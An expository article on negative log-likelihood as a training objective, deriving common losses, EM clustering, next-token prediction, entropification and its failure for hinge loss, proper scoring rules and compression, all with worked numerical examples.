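# Negative log-likelihood as a universal training objective, and where it fits poorly

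## What is negative log-likelihood, and what does minimising it do?

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly a probabilistic model fits a set of observations. It is the sum or average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to those observations, so it is low when those probabilities are high. Much of machine learning consists of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that training can change, to make the NLL as small as possible. Engineers train image classifiers this way, and also language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text. The underlying method is older than computers. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the British statistician Ronald Fisher defined likelihood and proposed choosing the parameters that maximise it. The practice is now so common that one might claim all learning is the estimation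 of probability distributions.

### Probability, density and likelihood

Where one can list the possible outcomes, a model gives each of them a probability. The full list is a probability mass function: for a fair die, one sixth for each face. Temperature is different, because it varies continuously and any exact value has probability zero. There the model supplies a density, a curve whose area over a range is the probability of that range. Fisher wrote the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as the probability that an observation falls in a small range $dx$:

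$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the density is everything before the $dx$. The density is a probability per degree, so it can exceed one. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 degrees, the density peaks at about 3.99 per degree, and a range 0.01 degrees wide at the peak has a probability of about 0.04.

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The formula is the same as for probability, but the data stay fixed while the model varies. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 0.125, and a coin biased to land heads 80% of the time does it with probability 0.512, so the biased coin has about four times the likelihood.

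This does not mean that the coin is four times as likely to be biased as fair. That depends on how common such coins are, which three tosses cannot show. Fisher took some years to separate likelihood from probability. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, traces the change from a 1912 student paper, where Fisher wrote of the "most probable set of values" for the parameters, to his 1922 paper, where he admitted the mistake and introduced "likelihood" as a separate term.

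### Log loss on ten days of weather

Over ten days, a town has five sunny days, three cloudy ones and two rainy ones. Model A gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% every day, while Model B gives each one third. Both models treat the days as independent, so the likelihood of each is the product of the probabilities it gave to the ten observed outcomes. This is $0.7^5 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.1^2$, or about 0.0000134, for A and $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 0.0000169, for B, so B fits slightly better.

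Products like these shrink fast, and after a thousand days the likelihood of model B would be about $10^{-477}$, too small for the standard 64-bit number format. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives numerical stability as one reason for working with logarithms. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. It also increases with its argument, so the model with the greatest likelihood has the greatest log-likelihood. Flipping the sign gives the negative log-likelihood, which that model minimises.

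For a single example, the log loss is $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome $y$ that occurred. The NLL is the sum or average of this loss over the data set.

| | Days | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on a sunny day (nats) | 5 | 0.357 | 1.099 |
| Log loss on a cloudy day (nats) | 3 | 1.609 | 1.099 |
| Log loss on a rainy day (nats) | 2 | 2.303 | 1.099 |
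| Total NLL (nats) | 10 | 11.217 | 10.986 |
| Average log loss (nats) | | 1.122 | 1.099 |
| Average log loss (bits) | | 1.618 | 1.585 |

Negative log-likelihood is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. Changing the base multiplies every value by the same constant (one nat is about 1.443 bits), so it doesn't change how models rank.

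Model A has a higher total negative log-likelihood than model B, even though it gave the highest probability to sunny days, which were the most common. Its total over the five sunny days is 3.71 nats lower than B's, but it gave the other outcomes so little probability that its total over the cloudy and rainy days is 3.94 nats higher.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A forecast of 50% sunny, 30% cloudy and 20% rainy does better than either model, with an average log loss of 1.030 nats (1.485 bits). No other fixed forecast can beat it on these ten days, and a little algebra shows why.

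Let $p$ be the distribution that the outcomes come from and $q$ the model. The expected log loss of the model is its cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $p$, which is the expected log loss of the true distribution. It does not depend on $q$, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra expected loss from using $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$.

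Makin (2022), in *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning*, explains entropy and KL divergence with a guessing game. One person hides a marble under one of four cups, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and another finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. A player who knows the probabilities asks about the likeliest cup first, then the next likeliest, and needs 1.75 questions on average, which is the entropy in bits. A player who believes that all four cups are equally likely splits them into pairs and always needs two questions. The extra quarter of a question is the KL divergence. A player who uses the first strategy when the cups are in fact equally likely also does worse, averaging 2.25 questions instead of 2.

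A wrong strategy can never come out ahead on average. The proof needs only the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. If $p$ is positive for every outcome, then

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) \;=\; \sum_y q(y) - \sum_y p(y) \;=\; 1 - 1 \;=\; 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every outcome. This result is called Gibbs's inequality. Outcomes with $p(y) = 0$ drop out of the sum without changing the conclusion.

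Let $p$ be the observed frequencies of the ten days. A model's average log loss over those days is its cross-entropy under $p$, which equals the entropy of $p$ plus the model's KL divergence from $p$. The entropy is 1.030 nats, and adding the divergence of 0.092 for model A or 0.069 for model B gives the averages in the table. The entropy is the same for every model, so any change that lowers a model's NLL lowers its KL divergence by the same amount. The NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

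The observed frequencies are only a sample, and a small sample, such as ten days of weather, is weak evidence about the unknown distribution behind it, such as a climate. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that many accounts use the same symbol for the unknown distribution, the sample frequencies and the model. Training moves the model towards the sample frequencies. Whether it also moves the model towards the unknown distribution depends on how well the sample represents that distribution and how well the model handles cases outside the sample.

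Counting how often each outcome occurs gives the best fit to the sample, and it works well for three kinds of weather. It fails for text because, as Aboulalaâ explains, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Almost every sequence is missing from even a huge collection of text, and counting would give each missing one a probability of zero. A trained model with parameters can instead apply what it learned in one context to similar contexts that never appeared in training.

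### Normalised and strictly positive models

A model is normalised if its probabilities over all possible outcomes sum to one or, for a density, integrate to one. It is strictly positive if it gives every possible outcome a probability greater than zero.

The proof above used normalisation when it replaced the sum of $q$ with 1. Without that condition, minimising log loss would be pointless, because a system could lower its loss without any information about the weather. If it could output any positive scores, it could give every kind of weather a score of 1 and have a log loss of zero each day. Scores of 1,000 would give a log loss of −6.9, and larger scores would lower it without limit.

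Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one means lowering another. Moving ten percentage points from rainy to sunny in the forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.91 nats over the five sunny days but raises it by 1.39 over the two rainy ones. A very small shift $\varepsilon$ in the same direction lowers it by $5\varepsilon/0.5$ and raises it by $2\varepsilon/0.2$, both of which equal $10\varepsilon$. The decrease and increase cancel for every pair of outcomes only when the probabilities are proportional to the counts, which is another way to show that the observed frequencies fit best.

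Strict positivity matters because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. If the ten days had included no rain, counting would have given rain a probability of zero, and the first rainy day afterwards would have made the NLL infinite however good the other forecasts were.

The raw output of a neural network is a list of scores, which can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The usual way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function, a name that comes from Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

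$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the scores for sunny, cloudy and rainy are 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 8.757. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The exponential of any finite number is above zero, so every outcome keeps some probability, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding 10 to all three scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

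Bridle also worked out the slope of the log loss with respect to each score, which is the outcome's probability, minus one if that outcome occurred. If the day turns out cloudy, the slopes are 0.844 for sunny, −0.886 for cloudy and 0.042 for rainy. Training moves each score against its slope, so the cloudy score rises and the other two fall. The sunny score falls furthest because sunny had the highest probability. Language models apply the same function to a vocabulary of tokens (words and word fragments). Aboulalaâ puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, each with a probability above zero at every step.

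### Error rates, calibration and misspecification

Log loss depends on the probability given to the correct answer, whereas the 0-1 loss depends only on which answer is chosen. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines the 0-1 loss as one when the prediction and the correct answer disagree and zero when they match, so its average is the error rate. Always choosing the most probable answer minimises this rate. Model A and the forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% both lead to a prediction of "sunny" every day, so both are wrong on five days out of ten, although their log losses differ.

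A model's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss attainable on the same problem. For expected log loss, if any model is allowed, the excess equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when the model gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider an event that has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its expected log loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.325 for a forecast that gives each group its correct probability.

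Training searches within a family of models, the set of distributions that the parameters can produce. The family is well specified if it contains the true distribution and misspecified otherwise. Suppose the true chances in the town are 50%, 30% and 20%, but the family contains only forecasts that treat cloud and rain as equally likely. The best forecast in the family is then 50%, 25% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.010 nats that more data cannot remove.

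### The universal claim

The strong form of the claim is that all learning is density estimation, which means learning the probability distribution that data come from. On this view, a learner is a normalised, strictly positive probability distribution, and training it means minimising its NLL. Supervised learning, where each input comes with its correct answer, is the special case of estimating the probability of an answer given an input. Makin's textbook makes a slightly weaker claim, that most of its loss functions, "but not all", are KL divergences in another form.

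## How are different learning problems written as density estimation?

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, makes density estimation part of the definition of a learner. An unknown distribution generates the data. A "learning machine" is a family of distributions, one for each setting of the parameters, together with a prior, which is a distribution over those settings before any data arrive. The loss is the NLL, and the error on new data is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learner's prediction. Watanabe does not assume that the family contains the true distribution. The theory also covers neural networks. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, explained to Filan that one can often change a network's parameters without changing its distribution.

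Defining learning as density estimation does not show that every useful learner fits the definition, so the claim also needs an argument. The University of Cambridge lecture notes *Deep learning* say that neural networks "should be thought of as probability models", and that the right measure of a network is the log-likelihood it gives to the data. The notes contrast this with a "prediction accuracy" mindset, in which an engineer invents any loss that seems useful and trains a function to minimise it.

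OpenAI's 2019 paper on the language model GPT-2 applies the idea to many tasks at once. Learning one task means estimating the probability of an output given an input. A general system performs many tasks, so it must estimate the probability of an output given both the input and a description of the task, such as "translate into French".

If this view is right, the losses that engineers already use should be negative log-likelihoods of some model. A few lines of algebra show that the most common ones are.

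### Squared and absolute error

Suppose a network predicts a number $f(x)$ from an input $x$, such as the noon temperature from the morning's measurements. A single number carries no probabilities. To get a distribution, assume that the observed value $y$ is the prediction plus random noise, and choose a shape for the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the normal distribution, the log loss of one observation is

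$$-\ln q(y\mid x) = \frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The second term does not involve the prediction, and a fixed $\sigma$ only rescales the first. The network with the lowest NLL is therefore the one with the lowest total squared error. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with a density of $e^{-|y-f(x)|/b}/2b$, where $b$ sets the width. Its log loss is

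$$-\ln q(y\mid x) = \frac{|y-f(x)|}{b} + \ln(2b)$$

so minimising the NLL now means minimising the total absolute error.

The choice of noise distribution affects the predictions. For five temperature readings of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 32 degrees, the best single prediction is the mean, 22, if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, and the median, 20, if it is assumed to be Laplace. The reading of 32 pulls the Gaussian prediction up because the Gaussian loss grows with the square of the error.

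Writing both losses as likelihoods also makes them comparable. The best total squared error is 130 squared degrees and the best total absolute error is 16 degrees, which cannot be meaningfully compared because their units differ. But if each model also learns the width of its noise ($\sigma^2 = 26$ and $b = 3.2$), the total NLL is 15.24 nats for Gaussian noise and 14.28 nats for Laplace noise, so the Laplace model fits these readings slightly better.

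The width can even depend on the input, which is one of the main arguments for the probabilistic view in the University of Cambridge's *Probabilistic deep learning*. Some mornings make the noon temperature harder to predict than others, so let the network output both a prediction and a width $\sigma(x)$. Apart from a constant, the log loss becomes

$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2} + \ln\sigma(x)$$

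If the prediction misses by 3 degrees, the penalty is 4.5 nats with a width of 1 degree and 1.6 with a width of 3 degrees. If the prediction is exactly right, the penalty is zero with the narrow width and 1.1 with the wide one. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a wide range only when its errors are large. Someone who started with squared error would have no obvious reason to write down this loss.

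*Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) extends the link between squared error and Gaussian noise to other losses on single-number predictions by matching each loss to its own class of probability models.

### Class labels

Predicting labels from a finite list requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, because a categorical distribution, which gives each label its own probability, can represent any distribution over the labels for a given input. For example, a network for recognising handwritten digits produces ten scores, the softmax function turns them into ten probabilities, and training minimises the log loss.

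Programmers often call this loss "softmax cross-entropy with one-hot coding". The one-hot code for the digit 3 is a list of ten numbers with a one in the place for 3 and zeros elsewhere. The cross-entropy between this list and the network's probabilities has ten terms, but nine are multiplied by zero. If the network gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.6, the remaining term is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51 nats.

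The University of Cambridge notes describe this formula as coming "out of thin air" from the "prediction accuracy" point of view, because the goal of reducing the number of wrongly predicted digits doesn't involve logarithms. Maximising the likelihood under a categorical distribution gives the formula directly.

### Clustering

Clustering means sorting data into groups without any labels to learn from. Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, describe how to treat the group as a hidden label $y$. The model gives a joint probability to the observation and its label, and the loss sums over the labels it might have had:

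$$-\ln q(x) = -\ln\sum_y q(x,y)$$

Suppose the data are the measurements 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the model has two equally common groups. Each group is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. If the means start at 2 and 4, the total NLL is 7.16 nats.

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm lowers the NLL by alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, it computes the probability that each measurement belongs to each group. The probabilities for the lower group are 0.982, 0.881, 0.119 and 0.018. In the maximisation step, it moves each group's mean to the average of all four measurements, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that group. The means become 1.66 and 4.34, and the NLL falls to 6.86 nats.

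Hu and Xing show why the NLL can never rise. For any distribution $r$ over the hidden label,

$$-\ln q(x) = \sum_y r(y)\ln\frac{r(y)}{q(x,y)} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(r(y)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, by Gibbs's inequality, so the sum on the right is an upper bound on the log loss. The expectation step sets $r$ to the model's own probabilities for the label, which makes the divergence zero and the bound exact. The maximisation step then lowers the bound, and the log loss cannot be above it. The exact expectation step takes too much computation for complex models, so researchers search for $r$ within a simpler family, which usually leaves a gap between the bound and the loss.

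### Text

The chain rule of probability breaks the prediction of a whole text into a series of smaller predictions:

$$q(w_1,\dots,w_n) = q(w_1)\,q(w_2\mid w_1)\,q(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots q(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

This is true of every distribution over sequences, so it adds no assumption. The weather models treated the days as independent, but here each word can depend on all the words before it.

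*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025) works through the input "The fat cat sat on the". After each of the six words, the model produces a list of scores for possible next words. Training treats each list as an unrelated classification problem, with the actual next word as the correct class, and averages the six log losses. A batch of $b$ sequences with $n$ tokens each gives $b \times n$ such problems.

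Suppose the next word is "mat", and the model gave the six correct words probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product, one in a million, is the model's probability for "fat cat sat on the mat" after "The". The total log loss is 13.82 nats and the average is 2.30 nats per word, the same as if the model had given every word a probability of 10%.

The chain rule also explains how a language model can learn the tasks in the GPT-2 paper without a separate loss for each. If a text contains an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation, in that order, then the product of the factors for the French words is the probability of the translation given the instruction and the English sentence.

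### Why supervised learning can ignore the inputs

The universal claim treats supervised learning as a special case of density estimation, yet an image classifier does not estimate how likely a photograph is. The chain rule shows why it does not have to. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$-\ln q(x,y) = -\ln q(x) - \ln q(y\mid x)$$

If separate parameters control the two terms, one can minimise each without looking at the other.

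For example, a barometer falls on 40 days out of 100 and stays steady on the other 60. It rains on 30 of the 40 and on 6 of the 60. The best model assigns a 40% chance to the barometer falling, and a chance of rain of 75% when it falls and 10% when it does not. The total NLL is 109.3 nats, of which 67.3 come from predicting the barometer and 42.0 from predicting rain. A model that instead assigned a 50% chance to the barometer falling would have a higher loss on the barometer, 69.3 nats, but its loss on rain would still be 42.0.

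Watanabe handles regression similarly, by writing the true distribution of the inputs into the model as if it were known. This distribution doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it has no effect on training. The method fails if the distribution of the inputs shares parameters with the distribution of the answers given the inputs, because the inputs then contain information about how to predict the answers.

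### Turning any loss into a distribution

Each derivation so far started with a model and derived a loss. For negative log-likelihood to be a universal objective, it must also be possible to start with any loss and find a model. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen claimed that this is possible for every reasonable class of models. Grünwald worked out a general method, called "entropification", in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty* (1998) and returned to the subject in *Viewing All Models as "Probabilistic"* (1999).

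Let $L(y, f(x))$ be the loss when the prediction is $f(x)$ and the answer is $y$. Entropification gives answers with a higher loss an exponentially lower probability:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\beta L(y,f(x))}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} e^{-\beta L(y',f(x))}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. $Z$ is the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to one (for continuous answers, it is an integral). The log loss of this model is

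$$-\ln q(y\mid x) = \beta L(y,f(x)) + \ln Z$$

If $Z$ is the same for every prediction and $\beta$ is positive, the predictor with the lowest NLL also has the lowest total loss. Grünwald calls such losses "simple".

For squared loss, the area under the curve $e^{-\beta(y-f)^2}$ is always $\sqrt{\pi/\beta}$, because changing the prediction $f$ only shifts the curve sideways. Dividing by this area gives the Gaussian noise model again, with $\beta = 1/(2\sigma^2)$.

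For the 0-1 loss with two possible answers, one answer always has a loss of zero and the other a loss of one, so $Z = 1 + e^{-\beta}$ whichever answer the classifier chooses. Under this model, every prediction has the same chance of being wrong. For example, that chance is 5% when $\beta$ is 2.94.

Rissanen's version in effect fixed $\beta$ at 1. Grünwald objected that this value is arbitrary and proposed learning $\beta$ from the data. The thesis illustrates the problem with two sets of points that have the same best-fitting line, but the points in one set lie twice as far from it. With a fixed $\beta$, the model's expected squared error is the same for both sets. With a learned $\beta$, it is correctly four times larger for the more scattered set. More generally, the best-fitting $\beta$ makes the model's expected loss equal to its average loss on the training data.

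Grünwald also proved that, for simple losses, maximum likelihood finds the predictor in the family with the lowest expected loss as the data grow, along with an accurate estimate of that loss. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and adds some technical conditions, but it does not require the family to be well specified.

One exception arises when the best $\beta$ is negative. If one classifier is wrong 30% of the time and another is wrong 90% of the time, maximum likelihood chooses the second and gives it a negative $\beta$, which amounts to reversing its answers and being wrong only 10% of the time.

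### Where the method fails

The hinge loss, an alternative to log loss for training classifiers, is not simple. The answer $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the prediction is a score $f$ whose sign gives the chosen answer, and the loss is $\max(0, 1-yf)$. It is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a correct answer of $+1$, entropification gives these values:

| Score $f$ | Hinge loss | Partition function $Z$ | Log loss after entropification (nats) |
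|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.135 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.135 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.050 | 0.049 |

Because $Z$ changes with the score, the log loss is no longer the hinge loss plus a constant, and it keeps falling after the hinge loss reaches zero. For scores between −1 and 1 it equals $\ln(1+e^{-2yf})$. This is the ordinary log loss of a softmax with scores $f$ and $-f$, to which the hinge loss is an alternative.

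Different scores also minimize the two losses. Suppose that for some input the answer is $+1$ in 70% of cases. The expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, while the expected log loss is lowest at 0.42, where the model gives $+1$ a probability of 70%. At a score of 1, the model would give $+1$ a probability of 88%. Another positive value of $\beta$ would not solve the problem, because $Z$ would still depend on the score. Grünwald's theorems do not apply either, because they assume that each predictor's $Z$ is the same for every input.

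Bissiri, Holmes and Walker avoid the problem by not modelling the data. They multiply a prior over the parameters by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ for the observed data, then normalise over the parameters instead of over the possible answers, which leaves the loss unchanged. For instance, one can use absolute error to learn about a median without assuming Laplace noise. The result is a probability distribution over parameters, but it doesn't require a density for the data, so it is not density estimation in the sense of the universal claim.

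### Three meanings of the claim

"All learning is density estimation" could mean that every learning problem can be written as density estimation, that minimising NLL is the best way to train, or that the resulting probabilities are true of the world. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

Squared error, absolute error, cross-entropy, clustering, next-token prediction and 0-1 loss can all be rewritten exactly as density estimation. Entropification cannot rewrite every loss this way and keep the same solutions; it fails for the hinge loss. Other constructions may cover more losses. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, for example, derives many standard losses by measuring how inconsistent the parts of a probabilistic model are with one another.

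However, rewriting learning problems as density estimation is weak evidence that density estimation is fundamental, because density estimation can itself be written as a special case of more general frameworks. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016), by Grünwald and Nishant Mehta, starts with a general loss and treats classification, regression and conditional density estimation as examples, with log loss as the loss for density estimation. Hu and Xing propose a broader "standard equation" with terms for experience, fit and uncertainty. Its special cases include maximum likelihood and learning from logical rules or rewards.

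Rewriting a problem as density estimation does little to improve training if the new loss has the same best predictor as the old one and differs from it only by a constant and a scale. According to the University of Cambridge notes, the probabilistic view offers no new techniques in simple supervised problems, only "a new spin on old techniques". Entropification also does not make 0-1 loss easier to minimise. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every chosen answer the same, so the loss has no slope for training to follow, and multiplying it by $\beta$ does not create one.

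The better evidence comes from problems where the model leads to a loss that people would struggle to invent. Examples include noise that varies with the input, and clustering, which has no correct answers from which to compute a prediction error. According to the University of Cambridge notes, it is often easier to imagine how a new kind of data arose than to guess a sensible loss for it. These are good reasons to design losses through models, but showing that the resulting loss beats every alternative takes theory or experiments that compare them.

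The derivations don't establish whether the probabilities are true, because the chain rule and the separation of inputs from answers hold for accurate and inaccurate models alike. EM will divide measurements into two groups even if there is only one. Grünwald suggests thinking of the distributions primarily as codes, in which data that fit the model have short descriptions. On this view, a probability need not match any frequency.

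A model can give some reliable probabilities even when others are wrong. Grünwald quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who remembered the mathematician Willy Feller denouncing Gaussian noise models in the 1950s because real errors are almost never Gaussian. People kept using these models with great success, partly because minimising squared error leads to the right mean whatever the shape of the noise, provided the model family contains that mean. The learned variance is then correct too, but the rest of the distribution may be wrong. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the best Gaussian gives an 8.3% chance to errors larger than 1 in magnitude, which never happen.

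Entropified 0-1 loss has the same limitation. In another of Grünwald's examples, a classifier is right 95% of the time, and its entropified model correctly learns an error rate of 5%. The classifier predicts "1" in 90% of cases and is always right when it does. It predicts "0" in the other 10% and is right only half the time. The model assigns a 5% chance of error to both predictions, although the true chances are zero and 50%. Anyone for whom a wrong "0" is especially harmful would be badly misled.

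A network with a categorical distribution can give each input its own probabilities, so it can avoid this mistake, but training does not guarantee that it will. The Cambridge notes describe an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in which a network gave a photograph a 57.7% probability of showing a panda. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, the network gave a 99.3% probability to "gibbon". Gressmann and colleagues argue for judging predicted distributions against outcomes the model has not seen, regardless of the method that produced the distributions.

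## Why the logarithm and not another loss?

Log loss is one of many losses that can score predicted probabilities against what happened. A reasonable minimum requirement for such a loss is that nobody can lower their expected loss by misstating the probabilities. A loss that meets this requirement is called a proper scoring rule, and its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Log loss is strictly proper by Gibbs's inequality.

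Some plausible losses are not minimised by the honest forecast. Suppose the loss is minus the probability given to the actual outcome, and the true chances of sun, cloud and rain are 50%, 30% and 20%. The honest forecast has an expected loss of −0.38, but a forecast of certain sun has a lower one, −0.50, so this loss favours exaggeration.

### Three strictly proper losses

The Brier loss, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the forecast and the one-hot code of the outcome. The spherical loss depends on the angle between them. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, write both as scores to maximise. Subtracting those scores from one gives the losses:

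$$\text{Brier} = 1 - 2q_y + \sum_j q_j^2, \qquad \text{spherical} = 1 - \frac{q_y}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

Here is what each loss gives for model A's forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain:

| | Log loss (nats) | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the day is sunny | 0.357 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| If the day is cloudy | 1.609 | 1.140 | 0.728 |
| If the day is rainy | 2.303 | 1.340 | 0.864 |
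| Expected loss, true chances 50/30/20 | 1.122 | 0.680 | 0.415 |
| Expected loss of the honest forecast | 1.030 | 0.620 | 0.384 |

The honest forecast does best under all three losses. The excess Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, here $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.06$, so it is zero only for the true distribution. Infinitely many other losses are strictly proper, because every bounded, strictly convex function of the probabilities generates one. Propriety alone is therefore not a reason to choose the logarithm.

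### The locality theorem

If it rains, the log loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to rain. Brier and spherical loss also depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability between sun and cloud. A forecast of 45% sun, 45% cloud and 10% rain has the same log loss as model A if it rains, but its Brier loss is 1.215 instead of 1.340 because it divided the remaining 90% more evenly.

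A loss is local if the only predicted probability it uses is that of the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, every smooth, local, strictly proper loss is the log loss, up to a positive scale factor and a constant added for each outcome. Shao and colleagues credit this theorem, which has a short proof using only some calculus, to a 1979 paper by J. M. Bernardo.

Let $f_i(q_i)$ be the loss when outcome $i$ occurs, and let the true distribution $p$ give every outcome a positive probability. The expected loss is $\sum_i p_i f_i(q_i)$. Because the loss is proper, this is lowest at $q = p$. Now move a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome $j$ to outcome $i$. The expected loss changes by about $\varepsilon\,[p_i f_i'(p_i) - p_j f_j'(p_j)]$. If the bracket were not zero, a small move in one direction or the other would lower the loss. So for every pair of outcomes,

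$$p_i f_i'(p_i) = p_j f_j'(p_j)$$

Next, hold $p_1$ fixed and shift probability between outcomes 2 and 3. The quantity $p_1 f_1'(p_1)$ stays the same, so $p_2 f_2'(p_2)$ must stay the same too, even though $p_2$ has changed. It is constant for all $p_2$ between 0 and $1 - p_1$, and since $p_1$ can be as small as one likes, it is constant over the whole range from 0 to 1. The same argument works for every outcome, with the same constant, which we can call $-A$. Then $f_i'(x) = -A/x$, and integrating gives

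$$f_i(x) = -A\ln x + B_i$$

Strict propriety requires $A$ to be positive. Its size sets the units, and no forecast can affect the charge $B_i$.

With two outcomes, the second step of the proof fails because fixing $p_1$ also fixes $p_2$, which leaves nothing to shift. For the same reason, every binary loss is local. The first step requires only that $p_1 f_1'(p_1)$ equal $p_2 f_2'(p_2)$ when the two probabilities sum to one, and many functions satisfy that. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) gives the binary Brier loss as $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, and shows that it is strictly proper. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer log loss for a yes-or-no question.

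For more outcomes, the argument's strength depends on the reasons for wanting locality. The practical reason comes from text, where the Brier loss of a whole passage includes the sum of the squared probabilities of every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ passages of 20 tokens. Log loss needs only the probability of the passage that occurred. Locality also lets the loss split along the chain rule without a partition function, as Aboulalaâ notes.

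Shao and colleagues get around this by applying the Brier or spherical loss to each next-token prediction separately. Each sum then has 50,000 terms, one per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax already computes the probabilities needed. If the loss is strictly proper at each step, only the true conditional probabilities minimise the total, and by the chain rule these give the true distribution over passages.

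One can also estimate the Brier loss from samples, without computing any probabilities, because the sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses two samples for each estimate. Across ordinary language models and training checkpoints, the resulting score had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy (negative because higher scores are better). Locality is therefore very convenient for text, but not necessary.

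### Log loss as the length of a code

A second argument for log loss is that it measures how well a model can compress data. If a sender and a receiver share a model, the sender can encode data in a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the model's total log loss on that data, in base 2.

The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to model A's forecast: sun gets 0 to 0.7, cloud 0.7 to 0.9, and rain 0.9 to 1. If the first day is sunny, the method keeps 0 to 0.7 and divides that in the same proportions. A cloudy second day leaves 0.49 to 0.63, and a rainy third day leaves 0.616 to 0.63. The width of this last interval, 0.014, is the product of the three probabilities.

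The sender now needs enough binary digits to identify a range inside the interval. The seven digits 1001111 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.6171875 and 0.625. The receiver repeats the divisions with the same model and reads off sun, cloud and rain. The ideal length is $-\log_2 0.014$, or 6.16 bits. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is.

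Shannon proved that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy of the source. As in the guessing game with the marble, using a wrong model adds the KL divergence to the average length. Code lengths can also be converted back into probabilities. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) do this with the file lengths of compressors such as gzip and use the probabilities to generate data.

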